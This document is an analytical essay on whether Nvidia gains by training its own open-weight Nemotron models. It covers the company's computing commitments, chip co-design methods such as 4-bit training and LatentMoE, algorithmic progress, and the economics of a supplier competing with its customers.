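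Nvidia could have as much computing power for research as OpenAI had in 2025 if it gave up some weeks of sales. That would be expensive, but possible for a company that made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October. Keeping pace with OpenAI would be harder, because Nvidia would have to give up sales continually. The first building at the Ohio site should open in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, and OpenAI will lease the site for 20 years, long enough to replace the hardware several times.

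A developer that serves paying users also recovers some of what it spends on computing power. OpenAI earns revenue from the chips that run ChatGPT, which helps pay for its research. Nvidia earns money from its open models mostly indirectly, if they lead people to buy more chips.

The discount on production also applies only to hardware. Nvidia would still have to pay for land, buildings and electricity to run its chips, and it warns investors that shortages of these could limit its customers' purchases. Suppose hardware makes up 60% of the lifetime cost of a data centre. Getting the hardware for a quarter of its price would save only 45% of the total, even if Nvidia lost no sales by keeping the chips.

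### What Nvidia has committed to its own computing

Figures in press reports for Nvidia's spending on its own computing range from $7 billion to $102 billion, but they cover different activities and periods.

The best-known figure for Nvidia's computing costs comes from its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, which reports $26.0 billion of multi-year agreements to rent cloud computing in October 2025, up from $12.6 billion three months earlier. The agreements were "to support our research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's service for supplying AI computing through cloud companies. In March 2026 the magazine WIRED reported the $26 billion as planned spending on open models over five years. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* repeats this and adds that executives had confirmed the plans. But Nvidia's wording also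 covered chip research, vehicle software and computing for DGX Cloud customers, so $26 billion was the most that could have gone to open models under these agreements, and the actual amount was probably well below it.

Nvidia has since described the agreements more narrowly. They totaled $27.0 billion in January 2026, when Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gave research and development as their only purpose. In July they totaled $29 billion, and Nvidia said they supported its open models and its software for autonomous vehicles. The models include Nemotron, as well as Cosmos and GR00T, which are for robots and other machines. WIRED's interpretation fits the July description much better than the description it was based on.

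Nvidia divided its July commitments as follows. Its fiscal years end in late January.

| Commitment in July 2026 | Purpose | Total | Due by January 2028 | Due after January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service agreements | Open models and vehicle software | $29 billion | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| Data-centre leases that have not started | Mainly designing and testing chips, networking products and systems | $25 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |
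| Leases for third parties | Data centres that Nvidia expects to pass on to others | $20 billion | None | $17 billion |
| AI cloud agreements | Capacity that Nvidia rents unless other customers take it | $36 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |

Nvidia's cloud and lease commitments had grown from $74 billion to $102 billion by late October, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). The first three rows of the table add up to exactly $74 billion, so the $102 billion probably includes leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to other companies. ABC Color reports that the commitments support work including chip design and testing, AI models, and vehicle software.

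The $102 billion is a poor measure of Nvidia's ambitions in AI models. Only $12 billion of the $74 billion is due by January 2028, and just over half is due after January 2031, mostly as rent on leases of up to twenty years. If the newer commitments follow the same pattern, Nvidia will have to pay about $17 billion of the $102 billion by January 2028. Much of the rest will pay for buildings where engineers test chips, which Nvidia would need even if it trained no language models.

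Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, reported a $7 billion cap on Nemotron's cloud computing through January 2028. This is the most useful figure for judging the project, although Nvidia has not published it. It is consistent with the July table, which lists $11 billion of payments for open models and vehicle software due by the same date. If the cap covers the same months as those payments, Nemotron could take nearly two-thirds of the money.

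At the assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, $7 billion would pay for 1.4 billion chip-hours, enough for about 80 runs of 10^26 FLOP. It would keep about 107,000 of the assumed chips running continuously from August 2026 to January 2028. Those chips equal about 430,000 H100s, or about half of what OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rent, and OpenAI will have grown in the meantime. Still, Nvidia has budgeted for far more computing power than a demonstration project would need, though less than the largest developers use.

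When Nvidia rents its own chips from cloud companies, it bears the full cost of the rent, even though it profited from selling the chips. Suppose it sells the $40,000 chip to a cloud company and rents it back for the chip's whole life for $60,000, which covers electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit. Nvidia makes $30,000 on the sale and pays $60,000 in rent, so it ends up $30,000 down. If it had sold the chip to a customer with its own use for it, it would have been $30,000 up, so using the chip cost Nvidia the full $60,000.

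Nvidia is nevertheless using more computing each year. Its research and development spending was 64% higher in the quarter to July 2026 than a year earlier. Within that, spending on computing grew by 127%, while spending on pay grew by 30%. These figures cover chip design as well as models, but they show that Nvidia will accept the opportunity cost when it thinks the work is worth it.

### When keeping the chips would pay

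If AI is so valuable, it may seem odd that Nvidia sells the chips instead of using them to build AI itself. The main reason is that the price already includes much of that value. A customer pays $40,000 for a chip because it expects to earn more than that with it, after paying for electricity and everything else. Nvidia gains by keeping the chip only if

V − E > (1 − m)P + q × m × P

where V is what the chip would earn over its life in Nvidia's hands, including any indirect benefit to its other business, and E is the cost of running it. When every chip has a buyer, the condition is simply V − E > P. AI can be enormously valuable without this being true, because what matters is how much Nvidia would earn compared with the price its customers pay.

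OpenAI and Anthropic start with a large advantage over Nvidia in earning money from running chips. Fortune (2026) reported Nvidia's view that computing power, rather than technology or demand, limits frontier developers' growth. If so, an extra chip lets them serve users who are already waiting, whereas Nvidia would first have to build a competitive model and find people to pay for it. Nvidia also gets paid soon after it delivers a chip, while the developer running it takes the risk that token prices fall. They fell by nearly 60% between May and November 2026, according to Kress. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers, by Fortune's count, which gives it a share of their success without running the chips itself.

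Some chips are worth more to Nvidia than to any customer. Nvidia has to test large systems to design its next generation of chips, and Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice-president, told WIRED that training models helps with this. A good open model could also lead other companies to buy more of its chips. The first few thousand chips probably bring most of these benefits, and each further thousand brings less. Nvidia should keep chips until one more would be worth no more to it than its sale price, and sell the rest. Its behaviour is roughly consistent with this.

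The rise in rents is the best argument for Nvidia keeping more of its chips. If the owner of a Hopper chip can charge twice the original rent years later, Nvidia sold that chip for less than it turned out to be worth. But Nvidia could collect such gains by renting out the chips, without training any models. It could also raise its prices, as it plans to do. Its agreements with some neoclouds, worth $32 billion in November, already entitle it to part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

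Better AI wouldn't necessarily lead Nvidia to stop selling chips. Even if models could do most AI research by themselves, making each chip's work much more valuable, the developer with the best models would gain most from another chip and could outbid everyone else for it. Nvidia would have a reason to stop selling only if its own models were about as good, or if it wanted to keep chips from rivals for some other reason.

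A fall in demand would change the decision more directly, because the company would lose fewer sales by keeping chips for itself. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had made for China, because it was left with excess stock and purchase commitments to suppliers. Nvidia would lose almost no sales by keeping such chips. The H20 was poorly suited to training large models because Nvidia had weakened it to comply with US export rules, but in a general slump the unsold chips would include Nvidia's best ones.

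In a slump, Nvidia's contracts with neoclouds would also leave it with computing power, because other customers would rent less of the capacity. Nvidia would owe rent on the rest whether or not it used it, so it could use those chips for research at almost no extra cost. At $5 per chip-hour over six years, the usual length of these contracts, $32 billion would pay for about 120,000 of the assumed chips, equal to a little over a quarter of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

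Other developers would also benefit from a slump, because chip prices would fall. If the price of the $40,000 chip fell to $20,000 and it still cost $10,000 to produce, the most Nvidia could save by using its own chip would fall from $30,000 to $10,000. Its cost advantage would be greatest if demand fell enough to leave chips unsold but Nvidia kept its prices high. To keep them high, it would have to withstand price competition from AMD, Google and all other chip sellers.

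## What chip design contributes to building better models

Nvidia knows far more about its chips than its customers do, although it doesn't get them much more cheaply. Its engineers can adapt a model to the chip, and adapt the next chip to the models it will run. Designing chips, systems, software and models together in this way is called co-design. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a good example because Nvidia published measurements for many of the model's design choices. These measurements show that co-design can make a model much cheaper to run, but they show only modest gains in capability. Nvidia's customers can also copy most of the design choices.

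### Training in 4-bit numbers

A circuit that multiplies short numbers is smaller than one that multiplies long numbers, so a designer can speed up arithmetic by fitting more of them on a chip. Short numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. Developers trained most large models in 16-bit numbers until they began moving to 8-bit ones. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do arithmetic directly in NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format. According to Nvidia's white paper on the Nemotron 3 family (2025), the peak speed of 4-bit arithmetic on its GB300 system is three times that of 8-bit arithmetic.

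NVFP4 stores each number in four bits, which can represent only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block of 16 numbers has its own scale, which multiplies these values. With a scale of 0.02, the smallest value above zero is 0.01 and the largest is 0.12. The scale takes up eight bits, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

Such coarse rounding can easily spoil training. If the chip always rounded to the nearest value, many small corrections to the model would disappear. Nvidia therefore rounds the corrections up or down at random. With a scale of 0.02, a correction of 0.045 has a 75% chance of becoming 0.04 and a 25% chance of becoming 0.06, so it is right on average. One unusually large number also forces a large scale on its whole block, which makes its neighbours round to zero. For part of the calculation, Nvidia mixes the numbers together before rounding so that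 none stands out.

Nvidia also uses numbers longer than 4 bits in the parts of a model that 4-bit rounding would harm too much. In Ultra, these parts include the last 16 of the 108 layers and all the attention layers. In Nano, 4-bit rounding turned up to 40% of the values in one type of layer into zeros.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by training in the 4-bit format, Nvidia copied Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens of training, switched the copies to 16-bit numbers and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, states that the 4-bit model's training loss (its error in predicting text) was on average less than 0.4% higher than the 16-bit copies' loss. At the end of the extra training, the gap was 0.33% for the first copy, 0.34% for the second and 0.03% for the third. The smaller third gap is not a good sign, because training was diverging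 in both versions by then.

Each copy had already been trained in 4-bit numbers on trillions of tokens, so the experiment can't show exactly how good a model trained entirely in 16-bit numbers would have been. But Nvidia had also compared smaller models and found a gap of under 1% for Nano and under 0.6% for a larger one, so the loss of accuracy seems to shrink as models grow.

NVFP4 therefore makes training faster with a small loss of accuracy. The overall speedup is smaller than the peak figures because chips also spend time on other arithmetic and on exchanging data. If the arithmetic that Nvidia moved to 4-bit numbers had taken half the total training time and now ran three times as fast, training would be 1.5 times as fast.

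### Mamba layers and LatentMoE

Most language models are Transformers, which use attention layers to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. The chip stores numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which it reads again whenever the model generates another token. In a long text, the cache can fill the chip's memory, and reading it can take longer than the arithmetic.

Nemotron 3 models replace most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced in 2024. A Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each token, so writing the 60,000th token takes no more memory than writing the 60th. The chip's memory size and read speed therefore limit the model less. Nvidia kept a few attention layers because they are better at retrieving exact information from earlier in the text.

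The summaries are large, though. If Nvidia stored them as 32-bit numbers, they would take more memory than the key-value cache of Ultra's remaining attention layers for texts shorter than about 64,000 tokens. Nvidia stored them as 16-bit numbers to save memory.

LatentMoE is Nvidia's version of the mixture-of-experts design. When a system handles only a few requests, it spends most of its time reading the experts' parameters from memory. When it handles thousands of tokens at once, the bottleneck is sending them between the chips that hold different experts. Both steps take longer when the list of numbers representing each token is longer. LatentMoE shortens that list, typically to a quarter, before the token goes to the experts and restores the length afterwards. This lets Nvidia use about four times as many experts and send each token through about four times as many of them.

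Nvidia tested this on two models of about 73 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on 1 trillion tokens each.

| | Standard design | LatentMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token sent to each expert | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 512 |
| Experts each token uses | 6 | 22 |
| Numbers sent per token in total | 24,576 | 22,528 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 48.3% | 52.9% |
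| Code | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Mathematics | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| Common sense | 81.7% | 82.1% |

LatentMoE is the clearest case of hardware knowledge making a model more capable, since scores rose with roughly the same compute. The gains are useful but modest, and the models tested were much smaller than Ultra. Nvidia published the design, so anyone can use it.

### Ultra's speed against other open models

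Nvidia compared how many tokens Ultra and three Chinese open models can generate in a given time on the same hardware.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ultra's throughput relative to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 40 billion | 5.9 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4.8 times |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 1.6 times |

All four models ran in NVFP4 on Nvidia's GB200 system, with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output per request. Nvidia tuned the systems to maximize total tokens rather than the speed of replies to a single user. It ran Ultra on TensorRT-LLM, its own serving software, and the other three on vLLM, an open-source alternative, so the figures compare combinations of model and software. With many users at once, the chips have to read nearly all of a model's parameters at each step, but GLM-5.1 has only 1.4 times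 as many as Ultra, so most of the 5.9-fold difference must have other causes. Nvidia's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Mamba layers from that of the software.

The long output also favours Ultra. With 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, Ultra was slower than Qwen3.5. A model reads its input many tokens at a time, so its reading speed depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic, and Ultra has 3.2 times as many active parameters. Qwen3.5 might therefore be better for a short answer about a long document, while Ultra suits long chains of reasoning.

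Nvidia measured speed on the 4-bit version of Ultra, but the accuracy scores it compares with rivals' scores come from the 16-bit version. The 4-bit version scores 53.9% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 56.4% for the 16-bit version, and 41.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 44.4%. On most of the other tests, the two versions are within about 1.5 points of each other.

The gain is mainly lower cost, since Nvidia's Ultra model is no more accurate overall than the best open models. Efficiency gains can still lead to better models by speeding up reinforcement learning. Generating attempts was usually the slowest part of Ultra's reinforcement learning. Nvidia made this step 1.46 times as fast by having Ultra's extra prediction components draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check. A developer can use the time saved for more training, but rivals with the same chips can do the same because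 the methods are published.

### Early hardware and access to customers

Nvidia has working chips before its customers do, so it can prepare software for the chips earlier. But it can't easily train a large model much earlier, because that takes thousands of chips that customers are waiting for. It used GB200 systems for Ultra's reinforcement learning, although it was already quoting the speed of the newer GB300 six months before Ultra came out.

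Nvidia's engineers also work on its customers' code. Jensen Huang told Patel that Nvidia has assigned an "insane" number of engineers to AI laboratories, and that speeding up a model by 50%, or even two or three times, is not unusual. Patel thinks the largest customers have to write such code themselves to get the last 5% of performance. Huang has an obvious interest in claiming larger gains. If he is right, the laboratories benefit, because their models run faster.

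These engineers presumably learn how a customer's model is built and how it divides work among chips. They have less need to see its training data or reinforcement learning tasks. There is little evidence of what Nvidia knows. In a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader notes that slides from Nvidia's 2026 developer conference matched the lengths of text that OpenAI's GPT-5 models accept. OpenAI publishes those limits, so the match doesn't show that Nvidia had inside knowledge.

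Frontier developers guard their methods closely. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data, then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the cause of the speedup in AI R&D was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic is unlikely to tell a chip supplier that trains its own models much more than it has to.

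Even a cooperative customer can't tell a chip designer much about models it hasn't designed yet. The blog post *OpenAI Trumps Nvidia* (sravps7, 2025) estimates that work on a chip starts about three years before its release. Engineers who started in late 2023 on a chip for late 2026 would have begun before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The post concludes that OpenAI is better placed than Nvidia to predict what future models will need. Huang counters that Nvidia's chips are programmable, so developers can try new designs on them, including hybrids like Nemotron's. This makes a wrong forecast less harmful to Nvidia, but every buyer of the chips gets the same flexibility.

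Nvidia can use what it learns from training models to design its chips. Nvidia's Kari Briski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs*, that the lessons apply to storage and networking as well as GPUs. "We are not going for AGI" (AI that matches people at most kinds of work), she added. A reasonably good model is enough for improving hardware. Nvidia has since promised "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 in some areas, so its aims may have grown.

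Nvidia also gives away much of what it learns, including its reinforcement-learning tasks and improvements to vLLM, which rivals use to run their own models. This makes sense for a company that earns its money from chips, but it leaves Nvidia with little advantage as a model developer beyond its engineers' experience and whatever it has not yet published.

### Algorithms and computing power

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the best evidence that chips are not the main thing separating Nvidia from the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Nvidia could perform that many operations in 90 days with about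 8,000 current chips. Anthropic may be unusual, though. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but it cannot see their figures.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated how fast algorithms improve. It put models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allowed comparisons between models that had never taken the same test, and then separated the effect of training compute from that of better software. Epoch AI summarises the result as about six times less training compute each year for the same capability. At that rate, a chip improvement that halves the cost of computing is equivalent to less than five months of algorithmic progress. Training Ultra took about a fifteenth of 10^26 operations, a difference that better algorithms would make up in about 18 months.

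Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) mentions an earlier estimate of threefold a year for pretraining alone, but its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends largely on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any model that caught up with them looked very efficient. If the higher estimates are even partly right, a company in Nvidia's position can match last year's best models with much less compute, but taking the lead is much harder.

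Many recent gains have come after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* cites figures from Kaplan's article comparing the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
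| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text, but o3 scored 12 points higher overall. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. Nvidia relied most on other developers' models in post-training, so it is weakest at the stage that explains o3's higher score.

But computing power also helps developers find better algorithms. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and some good ideas show their full value only at a large scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design it replaced grows as models get larger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute,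 so in its forecasts less investment in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

Recent progress at Anthropic shows why it matters what kind of computing one counts. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and thought that help from AI itself was the main reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that Anthropic had probably also increased its computing power for experiments. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. One formula he uses is

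speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is computing power for research. With the same labour, a company with half as much research computing would progress about 73% as fast (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). A company with half as much effective labour would need about 2.3 times the computing power to keep up.

The exponents are rough guesses, but they help to explain Nvidia's position. Its reported budget for Nemotron would pay for about half the research computing OpenAI had in 2025. By this formula, that gap alone wouldn't leave Nvidia far behind, but Nvidia may well trail in effective labour too. Frontier developers can use their best models for research before anyone else can buy them, and their staff have more experience of training such models.

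### Data, users and researchers

Some of Nvidia's experiments show the importance of training data. Adding a collection of legal texts and questions late in a Nano model's training raised its average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, from 64.6% to 74.7%. Adding questions based on encyclopedia articles raised its score on a test of factual knowledge from 40.2% to 50.2%. These gains are larger than those from LatentMoE, although each is for a single subject and the new data resembled the test.

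Nvidia can buy data as well as generate it. It paid outside companies for difficult questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. But it can't use all public data. One public collection had more than 97,000 examples of web research, and Nvidia kept only about 21,700 after removing those whose sources it had no clear right to use commercially.

User feedback is harder to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic can see when people correct their models, abandon a task or accept a piece of code. Nvidia sees much less of this because other companies run most copies of its open models. Coalition members such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can supply some of this feedback.

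*The $100M Worker* (Pueyo, 2026) reports that researchers are so scarce that technology companies have offered some of them pay packages of more than $100 million. He thinks such offers make sense because a better algorithm can save so much computing. Nvidia could afford to compete, since a hundred packages of that size would cost $10 billion, less than a sixth of its net profit in the quarter to October 2026. There is little public evidence on how many of its model researchers leave or where they go. Its model team is large, but Ultra's developers still left some promising ways of combining their teacher models untested for lack of "time and resource". Nvidia also says it is leaving the goal of building the leading model to others, which gives the people who most want to build one a reason to work elsewhere.

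The records of Meta and SpaceXAI show that money and chips are not enough to build a leading model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that could spend the billions such a model costs, and judges that three of them, including these two, had not succeeded despite their spending. Meta's laboratory had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Second Thoughts blames its results on dysfunction and changes of leadership. The judgment is harsh, since both companies still train models near the frontier, but neither leads. In *AI #196* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute", which would mean using its chips to run other companies' models for money.

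## Whether a supplier gains by competing with its customers

Even if Nvidia could build a leading model, it might earn more by leaving that business to its customers. Economists have studied the same choice in telephone networks, games consoles and operating systems, and the answer depends mainly on how much the customers compete with each other. If a few customers can add a large markup to the final product, the supplier gains by moving into their business. It can gain as much if someone else brings down the price of that product.

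### A chip monopolist and its customers

Suppose one company designs AI chips and one developer uses them to sell an AI service. Each unit of the service needs one chip, which costs 20 to make, and the developer has no other costs. Demand for the service is

P = 100 − Q

where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. The chip designer sets a chip price, w, and the developer then decides how much to sell. The developer's profit is (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w) ÷ 2. The chip designer knows this, so it chooses w to maximise (w − 20) × (100 − w) ÷ 2. The best chip price is 60. The developer sells 20 units at 80 each. The chip designer earns 800 and the developer 400, or 1,200 in total.

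If the two merged, the new firm would count a chip as costing 20 instead of 60. It would sell 40 units at 60 and earn 1,600. Total profit would rise and users would pay less. Separate companies earn less in total because each adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result, a problem economists call double marginalisation. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) credits the classic account to Augustin Cournot, who published it in 1838.

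Competition among developers has the same effect without a merger. If many developers sell the same service, none of them can charge more than the chip price. The chip designer then charges 60, sells 40 chips and earns the full 1,600 alone. The table includes two intermediate cases, in which a few identical developers each choose how much to sell given what the others sell.

| Developers | Price of the service | Units sold | Chip designer's profit | Developers' total profit |
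|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 10 | 64 | 36 | 1,455 | 132 |
| Very many | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1, merged with the chip designer | 60 | 40 | 1,600 for the merged firm | |

With three developers, the chip designer already earns three-quarters of the maximum. Merging is also less attractive than the last row makes it look, because the only developer would not sell itself for less than the 400 it already earns. That would leave the chip designer with at most 1,200.

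A chip designer can therefore make models cheap and plentiful instead of integrating, and a free model can raise its profit even if it is worse than the paid one. Suppose anyone can run a free model that is worth 10 less to each user than the single developer's. The developer can no longer charge more than 10 above the chip price without losing its users. The chip designer's best price is now 55, so the developer charges 65 and sells 35 units, and the chip designer earns 1,225 instead of 800. The free model raises the chip designer's profit even if nobody uses it, as long as the difference in value between the two models is no more than about 23.

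A shortage of chips changes the result. If the chip designer can get only 20 chips made, competition among developers can't increase sales, so it gains only by raising the chip price from 60 to 80. Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't raise its prices when demand rises and never sells to the highest bidder. So as long as Nvidia sells every chip it can get and keeps its prices steady, cheap models bring it little extra money. The benefit comes when it changes its prices, as it plans to for fiscal 2028, or when supply catches up with demand.

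### The single-monopoly-profit argument and its exceptions

An argument associated with the Chicago School of economics is based on the case with very many developers. According to this argument, a chain of production has only one monopoly profit to earn, and a company that controls one stage can collect it there, so it gains nothing by driving others out of the next stage.

Farrell and Weiser develop this into a broader principle, internalising complementary efficiencies, which is that a platform's owner gains from whatever makes its complements better or cheaper. Their example is a games console. Competing game makers would provide games worth $100 to each console buyer, while a monopoly in games would provide only $70 worth. If the console maker took over the games market and made $20 per buyer, it would be $10 worse off per console, because it would have to cut the console's price by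 $30. If it joined the market, broke even on games and raised their value to $105, it would gain $5 per console. By this reasoning, Nvidia should sell models only if it can do something its customers can't, and its models currently trail its customers' models.

Farrell and Weiser also describe eight ways in which the argument can fail. The most important for Nvidia is potential competition, because a complement can eventually help customers do without the platform. Netscape's web browser made Windows more useful in the 1990s, but programs written for the browser could have run on any operating system, and Microsoft set out to undermine it. The nearest equivalent for Nvidia is software such as Triton, OpenAI's programming language for AI chips. Patel pointed out that Triton can also produce code for other companies' chips. Huang answered that Nvidia contributes heavily to Triton. Those contributions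 keep it working well on Nvidia's chips but don't stop it from working on others. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* describes the general strategy of customers jointly creating free substitutes for something they buy from a supplier.

Controlling AI models, the complement to chips, would also make it harder for new chip designers to enter the market. If Nvidia owned the leading models and ran them only on its own chips, a rival would need good models as well as good chips. This would protect Nvidia's high margin on chips, which is a stronger economic reason for it to move into models than the profit it would make on them.

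Price discrimination is another exception. The same chip can help discover a valuable drug or answer questions for free, and Nvidia gets the same price for it either way. A company that sells the finished work can charge the drug company more. Farrell and Weiser give the example of cable companies. Video streaming makes their networks more valuable, but they might resist it because it would undercut their expensive premium channels.

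The argument also assumes that the supplier can charge what its product is worth. When regulators held down AT&T's prices for local telephone service, the company had a reason to make its profits on equipment instead. Nvidia can simply charge more for its chips because no regulator sets its prices.

Finally, managers can misjudge where their profits come from. Farrell and Weiser say that, in their experience, businesspeople are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with an in-house product. Nvidia now has a team of hundreds of people working on AI models, and they may want their work to be more than a way to sell chips.

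### How Intel, Palm and TSMC reassured their partners

A company that competes with its own supplier has good reason to worry. According to Farrell and Weiser, the supplier has more to gain from a good product than the company does, because it also profits from the extra platform sales. It will probably share information more freely with its own division than with outsiders. It can also design interfaces, time releases and set prices to suit itself. Companies that expect this may invest less or look for another supplier, even if their current supplier hasn't yet done anything to them.

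Intel, the main supplier of processors for personal computers, needed other companies to make the software and equipment that gave people a reason to buy faster computers. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) found that Intel didn't believe it had the capabilities to enter all these markets itself. It therefore had to encourage other companies to enter, although they rationally feared that Intel would "squeeze" them once they had invested.

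Intel did enter some markets. In the 1990s it sold large numbers of motherboards, the main circuit boards of computers, which helped its new Pentium processors reach buyers sooner. In other areas it helped to develop shared technologies, such as the USB connection, and let other companies build on them. Gawer and Henderson found that Intel used its structure and internal processes to make its promises more believable. A company can, for example, separate the engineers who help outside firms from the divisions that compete with them. Even so, Farrell and Weiser mention a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission that Intel had demanded intellectual-property licences from companies that depended on it.

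Studies of Google's Android system suggest that such entry can do less harm than partners fear. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and found that innovation among the affected apps increased. But *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* found that the threat of Google's entry may have pushed app developers into less profitable areas, though it may also have reduced duplicated work. Both studies probably understate Nvidia's risk, because app developers could hardly build their own Android, while several of Nvidia's largest customers are already designing chips.

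Some companies have separated the two businesses completely. Palm, which made an early handheld computer, decided to split its operating system from its hardware. Farrell and Weiser suggest that this may have reassured Handspring, which used Palm's system in competing devices. AT&T spun off Lucent, its equipment maker, perhaps because many of Lucent's potential customers were telephone companies that competed with AT&T.

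TSMC has gone furthest in avoiding competition with its customers. Since its founding in 1987, it has made chips to other companies' designs and sold none under its own name, so Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google can give it their designs without helping a competitor. Samsung also makes chips for other companies, but it sells its own phones and processors. Apple moved its phone processors from Samsung to TSMC in the mid-2010s, when Apple and Samsung were bitter rivals in smartphones, though TSMC's technology and capacity also mattered. Huang told Patel that Nvidia has worked with TSMC for nearly 30 years without a legal contract and can "completely trust" it.

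Nvidia can't reassure its customers that it won't compete with them as convincingly as TSMC can. TSMC's customers would notice at once if it started selling its own processors, so its policy of not competing with them is easy to check. Nvidia already publishes models, and whether a free model helps its customers or competes with their products depends on how good the model is.

### Open-weight models as a complement

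Nvidia made its public case for open models in a July 2026 letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter appeared a week after China's Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement had led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. Its signatories wrote that American leadership in AI would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than "one frontier AI model".

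According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, the signatories also argued that organisations can choose a model that suits the task and their budget instead of always paying for the most expensive one. They claimed that open weights encourage competition in models, chips, cloud services and applications. They acknowledged that developers have less control over a model once they release it, but preferred targeted safeguards to broad restrictions.

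Huang gave more specific reasons in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He said that somebody has to make open models and that Nvidia is good at it. Like Briski, he also said Nvidia learns from making them. When the interviewer asked whether Nvidia could keep up at the frontier of open models, Huang replied, "Winning that space is not important to us."

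A simpler, commercial explanation is that open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips by widening the adoption of AI, as Shepard notes. KSL's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $13B in big bet* adds that open models could offset some of the lost sales if Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft buy fewer chips as they develop their own. A free model prevents the developer from charging too much, as in the pricing example, and it also creates more buyers of chips, because a hospital or bank can run the model itself.

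Both explanations can be true, and the other signatories have similar interests. Microsoft rents out computing power, Dell sells servers, and IBM and Palantir help organisations use AI. None of the signatories that Business Standard names makes most of its money from selling access to closed models.

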